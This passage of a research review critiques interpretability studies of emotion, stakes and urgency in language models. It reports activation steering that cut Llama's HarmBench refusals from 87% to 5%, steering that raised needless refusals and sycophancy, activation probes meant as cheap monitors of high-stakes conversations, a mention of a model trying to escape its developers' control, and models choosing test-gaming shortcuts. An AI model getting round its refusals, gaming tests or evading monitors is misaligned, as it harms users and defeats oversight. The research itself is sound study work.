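| Aroused | Negligible | +0.50 |
| Calm | Negligible | −0.16 |

Arousal steering hardly changed valence, so the model can write more or less excitable text without making it more positive or negative. But steering valence in either direction raised arousal, and steering towards pleasantness raised it about as much as arousal steering did. The salience signals in the brain-scanning experiments had the same V shape. Sun and colleagues note that people generally rate very pleasant and very unpleasant text as more arousing than neutral text. An arousal score therefore partly measures how far the text is from neutral, and would rise with weight in most collections of emotional text even if the model had no weight axis.

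Very strong steering can also make the text too poor to judge. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, text steered towards joy had an average coherence of 8.45 out of 10, while text steered towards anger averaged 2.43 and contained a lot of swearing. The paper suggests that the anger vector encodes the intensity of negative feeling, but steering that only damaged the model's ability to write could have produced similar text.

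### Arousal and refusal

Sun and colleagues found that Llama refused more requests when steered towards calm and fewer when steered towards arousal, the opposite of what we would expect if arousal were the weight that a model gives to harm. Steering towards calm raised its refusal rate from 8% to 86% on XSTest, a benchmark that tests for needless refusals. Steering towards arousal cut its refusal rate from 87% to 5% on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Steering with random vectors changed refusal rates by no more than two or three percentage points.

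Those extreme figures come from the strongest steering, where 29% to 71% of the arousal-steered outputs were so abnormal that Sun and colleagues classed them as out of distribution. Weaker steering on HarmBench had smaller effects in the same direction:

| Steering strength | Probability that the reply starts with a typical refusal word | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.30 (calmer) | 96.8% | 93.5% |
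| −0.10 | 92.5% | 90.0% |
| 0 | 89.6% | 86.5% |
| +0.10 | 86.0% | 82.5% |
| +0.30 (more aroused) | 65.4% | 59.5% |

The cleanest evidence came from Qwen3-14B. Its refusal rate ranged from 95.5% at the lowest level of arousal to 67.0% at the highest, and fewer than 1% of its outputs were abnormal.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that arousal represents the weight given to harm, but weaker evidence against the idea that it represents weight in general. Sun and colleagues steered every token, so if arousal represents weight in general, they would have raised the weight of the user's wishes along with the weight of the harm, and refusals could have become more or less frequent.

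Sun and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, which they call lexical mediation. Refusals and helpful answers tend to begin with different words. In Llama, 83.4% of refusals began with "I", usually in "I can't", compared with 4.6% of helpful answers, many of which began with "Here". The vectors the model uses to score refusal words lie slightly towards the unpleasant and calm ends of the two axes. Steering towards calm would therefore make those words more likely without changing how the model assesses the request.

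To test this, they froze the scores of 21 typical opening words at their values from the start of the reply. Llama's refusal rate fell from 86.5% to 26.0%, whereas freezing the scores of 21 random words had no effect. Refusing evidently depends on the model being able to keep adjusting those opening words' scores.

It is less clear that steering works only through these words. Mild steering towards calm raised refusal by 3.5 percentage points (from 86.5% to 90.0%) when the words were free to vary, and by 18 points (from 26.0% to 44.0%) when they were frozen. The effect was therefore larger with the words frozen, although Sun and colleagues describe it as collapsing. One possible reason is that the frozen values already included the effect of steering on the first word.

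It is unclear why arousal steering controlled refusal more cleanly than valence steering, since refusal and compliance words differ about three times as much in valence as in arousal. On average, refusal words are at −0.011 for valence and −0.007 for arousal, while compliance words are at 0.012 and about 0. The paper gives the angle between the groups as 256 degrees, which would be mostly arousal, but these averages imply about 197 degrees, which is mostly valence.

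Steering Llama toward higher arousal also made it more likely to agree with the user. On questions about politics, its answers matched the user's stated opinion 78% of the time without steering, 61% when steered toward lower arousal and 84% when steered toward higher arousal. Refusal words can't directly explain this, because the model answered by choosing an option. Perhaps arousal makes a model more compliant in general. These results don't suggest that arousal makes the considerations in a request count for more. Refusal is also an indirect measure of that, because a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply.

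### Emotion vectors in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied the company's own Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more capable model. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. The researchers averaged its activations over each emotion's stories, then subtracted the average over all the emotions. Like centring, this removes what the emotions share.

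The first principal component of the resulting vectors accounted for 26% of their variation and correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.81. The second accounted for 15% and correlated with human ratings of arousal at 0.66. Both correlations cover the 45 emotions with human ratings. Sofroniew and colleagues do not find the pattern surprising, and expect that a simple model of word meanings might produce it too.

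The second component has enthusiasm and outrage at one end, and nostalgia and fulfilment at the other. This order does not match how much things matter, since a person can be enthusiastic about something as minor as a meal and fulfilled by something as important as a thirty-year marriage.

Another of their experiments is more relevant, because it changed how serious a situation was by changing only one digit in the prompt. The user reports feeling great because a dose of Tylenol has taken the pain away, and asks for help getting more. The dose is a safe 1000mg in one version and a life-threatening 8000mg in the other.

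The early layers showed no clear difference between the two prompts at the digit. In later layers, the vector for "terrified" was much more active for the larger dose, both in the user's message and just before the model's reply. The user is cheerful in both versions, so the vector evidently tracked the danger of the situation rather than the user's mood.

Severity and badness change together in these prompts, though. A bigger overdose matters more and is also worse, so activity that follows the dose could represent signed value. Prompts about rent would separate the two:

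| Prompt | Fear | Happiness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| I owe my landlord 1 month's rent | Low | Low | Low |
| I owe my landlord 12 months' rent | High | Low | High |
| My landlord owes me 1 month's rent | Low | Slight | Low |
| My landlord owes me 12 months' rent | Low | High | High |

A weight probe's output should increase with the number of months, regardless of who owes the money, but should not vary with the same numbers in a bus timetable.

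Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether emotion vectors affect the model's preferences. They wrote 64 activities, ranging from "be trusted with something important to someone" to helping to defraud elderly people, and had the model choose one from every pair. They used the choices to compute an Elo score for each activity. The more strongly an activity activated the "blissful" vector, the higher its score tended to be (a correlation of 0.71). For the "hostile" vector, the correlation was −0.74.

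They then steered only on the tokens that described half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' Elo scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that started level with its rival would then win about 77% of the time in the first case and 15% in the second. Across 35 emotions, the size of a vector's effect closely followed its original correlation with preference (r = 0.85).

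Steering on the tokens of one option is the right method for testing weight, but this experiment tested valence. Averaging over activities would also hide an effect of weight. If a vector for weight alone moved an appealing activity from 1,700 points to 1,800 and an unappealing one from 1,300 to 1,200, the average change would be zero. Plotting each activity's change against its original score would show the effect as an upward slope. This would be worth trying with vectors for emotions that are high in arousal but neither clearly good nor clearly bad, such as surprise.

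Emotion vectors overlap heavily with sentiment, at least in small models. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) computed vectors for eight emotions in two Qwen models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. The space spanned by these vectors contained 41% to 67% of the squared length of a sentiment axis, compared with about 1% or less for random spaces of the same size.

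Ablating the emotion space made the models worse at judging whether tweets were positive or negative, by 1.1 to 2.4 percentage points more than an equally large random change to the activations did. On film reviews, the extra loss was not statistically significant. Khan and colleagues conclude that they have not found a uniquely emotional mechanism. So when steering with an emotion vector changes a choice, signed value is enough to explain the change until an experiment rules it out.

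### Detecting that something emotional is present

The experiments with Llama and Claude mostly compared emotions with one another. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, compared emotional text with neutral text, so his method keeps what the emotions have in common, which centring removes. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short stories that each evoke one of eight emotions without naming any feeling. In one, a kitchen table is set for two, one plate is untouched, and a man's photo stands beside a small urn. Each story had a neutral counterpart on the same topic.

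In six Llama and Gemma models, linear probes separated the emotional stories from the neutral ones with an AUROC of essentially 1. They reached that level between 9% and 38% of the way through the network. Probes that identified which of the eight emotions a story evoked did slightly worse, scoring 0.933 to 0.989, though they scored almost 1 on texts with explicit emotion words. Keeman concludes that models have one mechanism, which he calls affect reception, for detecting that something is emotionally significant, and another for identifying the emotion.

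The difference in scores is weak evidence for two mechanisms, because the second task is harder and a single mechanism could score lower on it. One visual system, for example, can tell dogs from lorries more easily than it can tell eight breeds of dog apart.

Four of the eight emotions are negative (rage, terror, grief and loathing) and the other four are broadly positive (ecstasy, admiration, amazement and vigilance), yet the probe scores both kinds of emotional story above neutral ones. If the good stories were at +3, the bad ones at −3 and the neutral ones at 0, no weighted sum of signed value could produce that ordering. The probe must be detecting something that good and bad events share. Of all the results on emotion, this one looks most like evidence for a weight axis.

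But the stories do not show whether the shared property is emotion or importance. In his larger follow-up collection, *AIPsy-Affect* (2026), Keeman made the neutral versions by keeping the characters, objects and setting and removing "stakes, violation, threat, loss, moral transgression". In one story, a father discovers that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. In the neutral version, the fund has grown by four percent. The events in the first version are both more emotional and more important.

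Keeman ruled out the possibility that the probe was detecting vivid writing. He wrote 24 richly detailed but unemotional passages about subjects such as watchmaking and cave formations. The probe gave them an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the emotional stories, and classified none of them as emotional. But he also deliberately left human stakes, urgency, danger and moral weight out of these passages, so a probe that detected importance would have given the same result.

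Word choice may also contribute. In the follow-up collection, a sentiment tool that looks up words in a list scored the emotional stories differently from their neutral counterparts. None of the strongly rated words it found named an emotion, but some, such as "death", "died" and "wrong", refer to things that matter.

Separating the two properties would take four kinds of item:

| | Stirs feelings | Does not |
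|---|---|---|
| Important | Maya's father falls and lies on the kitchen floor all night | His insurance policy excludes care at home |
| Trivial | Two colleagues scream at each other about a mug | The canteen changes its brand of tea |

A detector would separate the columns if it tracked emotional significance and the rows if it tracked weight. *AIPsy-Affect* also contains 48 stories of moderate intensity, which researchers could use to check whether the probe's reading rises gradually. However, Keeman lowered the stakes and the emotion together in those stories too, and he has not yet tested them on a model.

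### What the patching transferred

To find out what the models do with this signal, Keeman used activation patching on a task in which a model reads a story and names its emotion. He copied the last-token activation from a run on text with emotion words into a run on a story without them. The patch succeeded in seven of eight pairs in each of the three models he reports when both texts had the same emotion, and in all 17 pairs when the emotions differed.

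Keeman infers that the patch transferred "affective salience" rather than a category. On this view, an activation from a text about rage signals only that something emotional is happening, and the model then correctly identifies the grief in the story in its input. If that were right, it would be good evidence that the model uses a general signal for both good and bad events.

The paper's definition of success does not support the inference. Keeman counts a patch as successful if it shifts the model's prediction towards the source emotion, which in this example is rage. A perfect success rate therefore means that the model moved towards answering "rage" every time, so the patch did transfer the category. His interpretation requires the model to have answered "grief".

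Earlier work also suggests that patching transfers a category. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, ran similar patching experiments on ten models, including a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that Keeman also used. In that model, copying the whole activation at the last token transferred the source emotion at a high rate from about layer 10 of 16 onwards. By then, the last token largely holds the answer the model is about to give, so copying the activation copies the answer. Keeman's success rates for mismatched emotions peaked at layer 9 in the same model and at layer 26 in the two larger ones.

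The numbers are also too small to support the contrast between matched and mismatched emotions. Each model had one failure in 25 pairs. A single failure placed at random would land among the eight matched pairs 32% of the time.

Keeman could settle the matter by reporting which label the model gave for each mismatched pair. Another test could use a source text that is important but unemotional, such as the insurance clause. If patching its early-layer activation into a neutral story made the story count for more in a later decision, the activation would contain something closer to weight than to emotion.

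### Relevance to a person's goals

Appraisal theory, which goes back to the psychologists Magda Arnold and Richard Lazarus in the 1960s, makes a distinction much like the one between weight and direction. As *Evaluating Subjective Cognitive Appraisals of Emotions from Large Language Models* (2023) summarises it, emotions arise from how people interpret situations that are important to their well-being. People appraise whether an event is relevant to their goals at all, and also whether it helps or hinders those goals. For Maya, clearing her debts and losing her father's carer are both highly relevant, but the first helps and the second hinders. A stranger's new haircut is irrelevant to her goals, so it hardly makes sense to ask whether it helps them.

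Language models seem to respond to both general relevance and congruence, which is how well an event fits a person's goals. *CAREBench* (2026) intervened on the appraisals behind models' emotion ratings and compared the resulting changes with those in human ratings. The match was closest for these two appraisals. This shows that the distinction affects models' answers, but the benchmark did not examine activations.

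Tak and colleagues examined activations, and their dataset includes the ratings needed to test for relevance. It contains about 6,800 short descriptions of events, written by the people who experienced them, such as "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" and "A housemate came at me with a knife". The writers named their emotion and rated the event from 1 to 5 on more than twenty appraisals, with separate ratings for goal-relatedness (whether the event was relevant to their goals), goal support (whether it helped) and the urgency of responding.

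However, Tak and colleagues analysed only some of the appraisals. They discuss results for pleasantness, other-agency (whether somebody else caused the event) and predictability, but not for goal-relatedness.

Their method would suit it well. For each appraisal, they trained a linear probe to predict the rating and steered with the probe's vector. Before steering, they removed the vector's overlap with all the other appraisal vectors, using the same kind of subtraction as Gram–Schmidt. At layer 9 of the small Llama model, adding the pleasantness vector produced more answers of "joy" and "pride". Adding the other-agency vector produced more "anger", and subtracting it produced more "guilt". Steering at late layers had little effect, and the effects of steering at early layers did not match the theory.

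Adding the goal-relatedness vector while holding pleasantness and goal support fixed should make "neutral" and "boredom" less common. It should also make joy more common after good events, and fear or sadness more common after bad ones. A signed-value vector would instead make pleasant emotions more common and unpleasant ones less common.

Researchers could also use the existing ratings to run the transfer test described earlier. They would train a probe for goal-relatedness on events that helped the writer's goals and test it on events that hindered them. They would have to read the activations before the model starts to select an emotion word, because at the last token, where Tak and colleagues read them, a probe could score well just by detecting that the model was about to output "boredom".

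Even a successful probe would measure relevance to the writer's goals in general. To test whether it tracks weight in a particular decision, researchers could give the model a text that mentions both Maya's job offer and the cup final victory. A relevance probe should score the victory highly because she cares about it, while a probe for weight in her decision should score it near zero.

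## Stakes and urgency

The stakes of a decision are how much could be gained or lost depending on what is done, and its urgency is how soon something must be done. Stakes and urgency belong to a whole decision, while weight belongs to one consideration within it, so the three can come apart:

| Decision | Consideration | Stakes | Urgency | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should Maya take the job? She has two months to decide. | Her father needs daily care | High | Low | High |
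| Should Maya take the job? She has to answer tonight. | The office is near a pool | High | High | Low |
| Should Maya start on the 1st or the 8th? She has to answer tonight. | A friend's party is on the 7th | Low | High | Low |

A simple measure of the stakes is the total weight of everything that turns on the decision, which is 22 for Maya's job offer.

The table has no row with low stakes and a heavy consideration, because a single consideration can't matter more than everything at stake in the decision. Heavy considerations therefore occur only in high-stakes prompts. In a mixed collection of prompts, a probe for stakes will look like a probe for weight, even if it can't distinguish the consideration about Maya's father from the one about the pool. Separating stakes from weight requires comparing considerations within one prompt.

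A prompt can also mention something grave that doesn't depend on the decision. If Maya's father were in intensive care and she asked which card to buy him, the choice would have low stakes, but a probe that responds to serious topics would give the prompt a high score.

### A probe for high-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to flag conversations in which a lot depends on what a language model does. They intended it as a first filter that uses little compute, so that a company could send only the flagged conversations to a slower and more accurate monitor.

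GPT-4o wrote the training data, about 8,000 short messages. When the researchers asked it directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, it relied too much on a few obvious words, so they split the job into steps. GPT-4o first wrote pairs of situations with the same topic and the same kinds of people. In one pair, a teacher and her students discover that a chemical plant is dumping waste into the sea, while another teacher's students lose interest in a composting project. GPT-4o then wrote a message that somebody in each situation might send, keeping the two messages as similar as it could. The messages varied in language, length, style and tone, which could be casual, angry, vulnerable or overly polite.

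Varying the tone is a strength because it separates stakes from expressed emotion. For example, one low-stakes message is a furious demand to stop arguing about where to have dinner. Probes trained on messages in one tone worked about as well on messages in other tones, so they are probably not just detecting agitated writing.

GPT-4o also rated each message's stakes from 1 to 10 and gave its confidence in the rating. McKenzie and colleagues discarded messages with a rating from 4 to 7 or a confidence below 8. They also removed messages that a word-counting classifier could sort too easily because of words such as "minor" or "trivial". Discarding the middle ratings makes the labels cleaner, but it means the probe learned to separate two extremes. Doing this well does not show that its score rises steadily with the stakes, as a measure of degree should.

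The best design was an attention probe, which reads the activations of every token at layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. One learned vector gives each token a stakes score, and another sets that token's weight in the average. Suppose three tokens have stakes scores of 3, −1 and −1. With equal weights, the average is 0.33, which the probe would convert into a 58% probability of high stakes. If the first token instead gets 80% of the weight and the others get 10% each, the average is 2.2 and the probability is 90%. In one example from the paper, the word "jammer" had a high stakes score, but "research" and "purposes" got more weight, so the probe classified the message as low-stakes.

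McKenzie and colleagues tested the probe on six outside datasets: conversations that include harmful requests, prompts written to provoke harmful answers, exchanges in which a model uses software tools, medical reports, doctor-patient conversations, and social media posts about mental health. GPT-4o labelled these too, and the researchers again removed the ambiguous cases. The probe's average AUROC was above 0.95 on the development portions and 0.916 on the test portions. A classifier that used only word statistics did far worse, so the probe had learned more than a list of alarming words.

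Larger language models did somewhat better than the probes when prompted to classify the conversations directly. The difference was clearer at a strict threshold, with only 1% of the low-stakes conversations flagged by mistake. At that threshold, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%.

The probe needs much less compute, though. For a conversation of 1,000 tokens, it needs about 16 million arithmetic operations, while a separate model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 trillion. This assumes the monitored model is already running, so producing its activations takes no extra compute.

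The two methods also work well together. In what the paper calls a cascade, the probe scores every conversation, and a larger model rescores those closest to the probe's median score. The final score for the rescored conversations is the average of the two. Sending 40% of conversations to a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model worked about as well as sending all of them. No combination beat the best result from prompting Llama-3.3-70B alone.

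### Whether "high stakes" includes good outcomes

McKenzie and colleagues define high-stakes interactions in two ways. Their paper's abstract describes them as ones that might lead to "significant harm", and the introduction as ones where the model's output could lead to "substantial real-world consequences". A chance to win a life-changing scholarship meets the second definition but not obviously the first. The labelling instructions don't make clear which definition applies, because they left GPT-4o to decide whether a situation was high-stakes using its "prior knowledge". People who checked a sample agreed with GPT-4o's labels 87% of the time and with each other 78% of the time, so the labels are reasonable, but these figures don't show which definition GPT-4o used.

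The data lean heavily towards harm. GPT-4o based each pair of situations on one of 17 "impact factors", such as permanent harm, loss of reputation and manipulation. A few are neutral, such as financial consequences and mass impact, but none is a benefit. The word "delightful" was among the best predictors of low stakes. Five of the six outside datasets consist of harmful requests, medical text or posts about mental health. The paper doesn't report how many high-stakes items mainly involve a possible gain, but there are probably few.

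If so, the probe could have learned to detect danger. As shown earlier, a probe that detects only badness has an AUROC equal to the share of heavy items that are bad. Likewise, if 92% of the high-stakes items were threats, a perfect detector of badness would have an AUROC of 0.92, about what this probe achieved. The probe's AUROC therefore can't establish whether it detects stakes or badness.

The data also mix stakes with urgency. Two of the impact factors are "immediate emergency response" and "rapid financial or market decisions", and "emergency" was one of the words that best predicted high stakes. The probe classified a message as high-stakes when its writer had walked through the "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery. When the researchers deleted the word "emergency", the probe classified the message as low-stakes.

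A small crossed design would show how much of the score is danger:

| | Little depends on it | A lot depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Which form gets my school the £20 refund? | Which form gets my school the £2 million grant? |
| Loss | Which form spares my school the £20 fine? | Which form spares my school the £2 million fine? |

A probe for stakes should score both questions on the right above both on the left. A probe for danger should give a high score only to the £2 million fine. Missing a grant is also a loss, so the rows differ only in how the question describes the outcome, but that is enough to expose a probe that depends on words like "fine". The set also needs a question that mentions £2 million when the money isn't at stake, such as how to spell the amount on a poster, to test whether the probe is just responding to the number.

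Even if the probe passed, it would measure stakes rather than weight, because it gives the whole conversation one score. But it computes that score from a score for each token, and the token scores could be tested for weight. If they track weight, the tokens in Maya's prompt about her father and her debts should both score higher than those about the pool and the software. If only the tokens about her father scored high, that would again suggest that the probe tracks danger. McKenzie and colleagues have released their code and training data, so this experiment would take little work.

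The paper mentions good outcomes once, when it suggests future work on probes for situations with large risks or upsides for the AI model itself, such as when the model could be caught trying to escape its developers' control. A probe trained only on threats might miss the upsides.

### Steering with a high-stakes vector

Cahyono and Subramanian (2025), in *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, tried to make Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct treat a question as more or less serious. They averaged its activations at a middle layer over 50 high-stakes prompts, subtracted the average over 50 low-stakes prompts, and added or subtracted the resulting vector while the model answered. They report that adding the vector on low-stakes prompts made the model more cautious, and that subtracting it on high-stakes prompts made the model more confident and directive. They also report that adding or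 subtracting more of the vector had a larger effect.

Their high-stakes questions have one advantage over McKenzie and colleagues' data, which is that they include good prospects, such as a well-paid job overseas and a child who would bring "immense joy", as well as abusive partners and armed conflict. A vector for weight should not encode whether a prospect is good or bad, and averaging over both kinds cancels some of that signed value. But the bad prospects outnumber the good ones, so the average probably still encodes some badness.

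The questions also all concern break-ups, careers, children, relocation or investments, while the one low-stakes prompt asks whether to go for a walk or stretch. The vector could therefore represent money and relationships as well as high stakes, and the model's answer to the question about the walk suggests that it does. Without steering, Qwen replied that walking is better for the heart and stretching for flexibility, but with the vector added, it wrote "Before purchasing a new laptop, consider your long-term financial goals".

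That answer is cautious, but it is about a purchase, which the prompt doesn't mention. If the vector had made the considerations in the prompt matter more, the answer should have treated the choice between walking and stretching as more serious, perhaps with questions about injuries or a heart condition.

In the other example, the prompt is about quitting a stable job to become a freelance artist, but even without steering, the model calls some unspecified behaviour abusive and recommends breaking up. The paper may have paired the wrong prompt and answer. After subtraction, the model wrote "Choose preference based on preference and circumstances", which is barely coherent. It is also less directive than the unsteered answer, so the example contradicts the claim it is meant to illustrate.

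Cahyono and Subramanian report no measure of how cautious the steered answers are, such as ratings from people who don't know which answers were steered. They also don't compare the vector with a random one of the same length or with one for another property. Two examples can't show whether this vector has any effect that another disturbance of the same size wouldn't have. They call the experiment early work.

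Caution would be a poor measure of stakes in any case. One of the questions comes from somebody thinking of fleeing a war, and another from somebody whose partner has been violent and who asks whether to leave immediately. The stakes are high in both, but a model that gave the partner's violence more weight should recommend leaving more firmly. Hesitation makes sense at high stakes when the reasons are balanced or facts are missing, but not when a strong reason clearly favours acting. A vector that adds hesitation everywhere changes the model's manner rather than the weight it gives to reasons.

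### Urgency

The work on urgency is smaller in scale. Usman (2026), in *Under Pressure*, gave Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a very small model, four coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, such as adding up a list of any length in constant time. After its first attempt, the model received one of eight follow-up messages. The urgent one said that the system was down and that every minute was costing real users. The one Usman calls "approval" said that senior leaders were watching the demonstration and would judge the model by what it produced next. A calm message asked for a truthful answer.

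Usman averaged the model's activations over the 20 responses to each message and subtracted the average for the calm message. The urgency and approval vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.957, so they pointed in almost the same direction. This may be because the model has a general representation of pressure, or of stakes, and none specific to deadlines. The messages fit this explanation, because the urgent one makes the consequences of failure worse as well as shortening the time, and the approval one also says that a lot depends on the next answer.

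However, the method could produce a high similarity without any shared representation, because it computes both vectors by subtracting the same calm average. For example, if the calm responses average (10, 0), the urgent ones (0, 1) and the approval ones (0, −1), subtracting the calm average gives (−10, 1) and (−10, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.98. The similarity is high mostly because the calm average is far from the other two. Subtracting the average of all the other conditions would help, and so would using a neutral message that doesn't ask for honesty.

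The vectors may also reflect what the model wrote. Usman took the activations from the last token of each response, at the last of the model's 24 layers. Seven of the 20 calm responses contained words admitting that the task was impossible, compared with three of the urgent ones and none of the approval ones. Much of the similarity between the vectors might come from their pointing away from a direction that represents this admission. Reading the activations at the end of the follow-up message, before the model starts to reply, would avoid this problem. Stating the deadline and the consequences of missing it in separate sentences, and varying each independently, would show whether urgency has an axis separate from stakes.

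The steering experiment in the same paper used neither the urgency vector nor the approval vector. It used one from a "pressure" message, which said that only the visible tests counted and that a narrow shortcut was acceptable. Usman measured the probability that a model would choose the shortcut in four forced choices:

| Model | No steering | Pressure vector added | Pressure vector subtracted |
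|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 15.8% | 11.8% | 27.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 51.8% | 58.7% | 44.8% |

The vector had the expected effect in the larger model and the opposite effect in the smaller one. With only four prompts, either result could be due to chance. The message also explicitly permitted cheating, so even a real effect would not show that the model uses urgency. A vector's length also did not indicate how much it mattered for behaviour. The urgent message moved the activations furthest from the calm average, but only 3 of the 20 responses to it contained language about shortcuts, compared with 11 of the 20 responses to the pressure message.

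Sparse autoencoders seem to offer a more direct approach, since some of their features are labelled as relating to urgency. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering Through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, list several in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including "themes related to urgency and limited time", "terms related to urgency and quick action" and "instances of critical conditions or emergencies". They were looking for features that would make the model prefer a small reward soon over a larger one later, and used GPT-4o-mini to pick out the relevant ones from their labels.

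Wang and colleagues made the refined vector by combining 16 chosen features with an ordinary steering vector and subtracting 88 others they considered noise. Steering with it raised the share of short-sighted answers from 24% to 44% on 50 questions. They did not steer with an urgency feature on its own, so the result doesn't show what any one of those features does.

Researchers usually produce labels like these by having a language model describe what a feature's most strongly activating passages have in common. A good label is evidence about those strongest activations, but it doesn't establish that the feature is active whenever something is urgent, that its activity rises as a deadline gets closer, or that the model uses it when making a decision. A feature labelled "urgency or importance" would be especially hard to interpret, because the label combines two properties that need to be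 separated. The feature might respond to only one of them, or just to words such as "urgent" and "critical".

Four sentences would be a start on finding out:

| | Close deadline | No deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A lot depends on it | The antidote works only if she takes it in the next four minutes | He is deciding whether to donate a kidney |
| Little depends on it | The vote on the office biscuits closes in four minutes | He is deciding which mug to keep at work |

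None of the four examples contains the word "urgent", "important" or "critical". A feature for urgency should be active on both examples in the left column, and a feature for importance should be active on both in the top row. A feature that responds to "URGENT: office biscuits" but to none of the four examples is detecting the word "urgent".

Importance can also be confused with emphasis, or which words a speaker stresses, but a stressed word need not refer to anything that matters. In *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) found that a linear probe on Qwen3.8 27B predicted the stress on words in audiobooks more accurately (66.7%) than the model did when prompted (62.0%).

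### How models behave near a deadline

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) varied the information models received about a deadline while keeping the stakes (the possible payoffs) fixed. Two copies of GPT-5.1 had four to six minutes to negotiate a job contract. They reached a deal in 4% of 300 negotiations when they were told the time limit only at the start, and in 32% when each message also stated the time remaining. First offers were worth almost the same amount in both conditions. The main difference was that models given time updates accepted offers more readily, with the odds of accepting an offer of a given value more than six times higher.

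This is roughly how urgency should work if it is separate from weight. With thirty seconds left to decide, a good salary doesn't matter more, but it makes less sense to hold out for a better one.

The effect depended on the model and the form of the reminder. Describing urgency in words sometimes worked better than a numerical countdown, and telling models to keep track of the time themselves helped some and hurt others. When the limit was set in turns instead of seconds, GPT-5.1 reached a deal in at least 98% of negotiations, so it was able to bargain.

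The behaviour alone doesn't show whether the models lost track of the time or kept track of it and failed to act. A probe for urgency could help answer this in an open model. If the probe's score rose as the deadline approached, even when no message stated the time remaining, the model would be tracking the deadline without using it. If the score rose only after a message stated the time remaining, the model would be responding to that message.

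### How models' choices respond to stakes

Three studies from 2026 found that raising the stakes affects different models differently. The effects should be similar if models represent stakes in a common way and use them consistently.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, offered models a choice between a sure sum and a gamble with equal chances of two payoffs. The gamble paid either half its average value or one and a half times that value, so a gamble worth $10 on average paid $5 or $15. The researchers then scaled it up in steps to an average of $10 million. They measured how far below the average the sure sum could fall before the model preferred the gamble:

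| Model | Discount accepted at $10 | Discount accepted at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | About 10% | About 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | About 5% | About 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | About 5% | About 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 0% | About 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-8B | Near 0% | Within 4% of zero |

At the top of the scale, Claude Sonnet 5 treated a sure $7.6 million as equal to a gamble worth $10 million on average.

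Multiplying the weight of every consideration by the same number would leave the choice unchanged, so the possible loss must have grown in importance relative to the possible gain. Compared with a sure $7.6 million, the gamble offers an equal chance of gaining $7.4 million or losing $2.6 million. A model is indifferent between the two only if each dollar lost counts about 2.8 times as much as each dollar gained (7.4 divided by 2.6). At $10, where Sonnet would take a sure $9, the ratio is 6 to 4, or 1.5.

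That calculation treats the sure sum as the starting point. Alternatively, each extra dollar may affect the model's choice less when the sums are large. Mikaelson and colleagues did not try to separate the two explanations. Under either one, a probe trained on the size of the sum would miss the change in the balance between gain and loss, which is what affects the choice.

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) varied the stakes in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. They stated the outcomes as penalties in the prompt and multiplied them all by one of ten numbers between 0.01 and 1,000. In standard game theory, this only changes the units and should not affect the players' choices.

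The size of the penalties made some difference to all five models tested. Grok 4.20 varied most, cooperating in 27% of its decisions at one scale and 91% at another, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed between 37% and 45%. Grok and GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated more as the penalties grew, but Qwen3 235B cooperated slightly less. Six of the ten pairs of models had negatively correlated cooperation patterns, so averaging over the models hid much of the effect.

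The largest changes were among the smallest penalties, where the prompt contained fractions. Raising the original penalties to very large ones had no consistent effect. Some models may therefore have been responding to how a number like 0.06 looks rather than to how much was at stake. Researchers can check a probe for this problem by writing the same amount in several ways, such as 0.06 of a year and three weeks, and seeing whether the score stays about the same.

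In *CONTEXTADAPT*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026) varied the stakes in professional dilemmas about honesty, confidentiality and respect for people's choices. They wrote a low-stakes and a high-stakes version of each scenario. Both versions fell on the same side of any threshold in the professional rules, so they had the same right answer. Twelve models answered appropriately 93.7% of the time in the high-stakes versions and 83.4% in the low-stakes ones. Three of the twelve also judged all the answers, and the gap was between 9 and 12 percentage points with each judge.

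The results behind the average vary widely. In medical scenarios about honesty, Llama 3.1 70B always disclosed what the patient should know when the consequences were serious, but did so only 8.8% of the time when they were minor. In medical scenarios about confidentiality, the rules required silence whether the stakes were high or low, and ten of the twelve models did worse when the stakes were high. Gemma 3 27B's rate of appropriate answers fell from 92.5% to 30.0%.

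If higher stakes make a model more inclined to disclose, that would explain both results, because disclosing is right when the rule requires honesty and wrong when it requires silence. A more severe outcome seems to add weight to the harm that might follow from saying nothing, while the duty of confidentiality weighs about as much as before. The stakes of the whole decision rise because one consideration has gained weight, and we can only tell which one by measuring the considerations separately.

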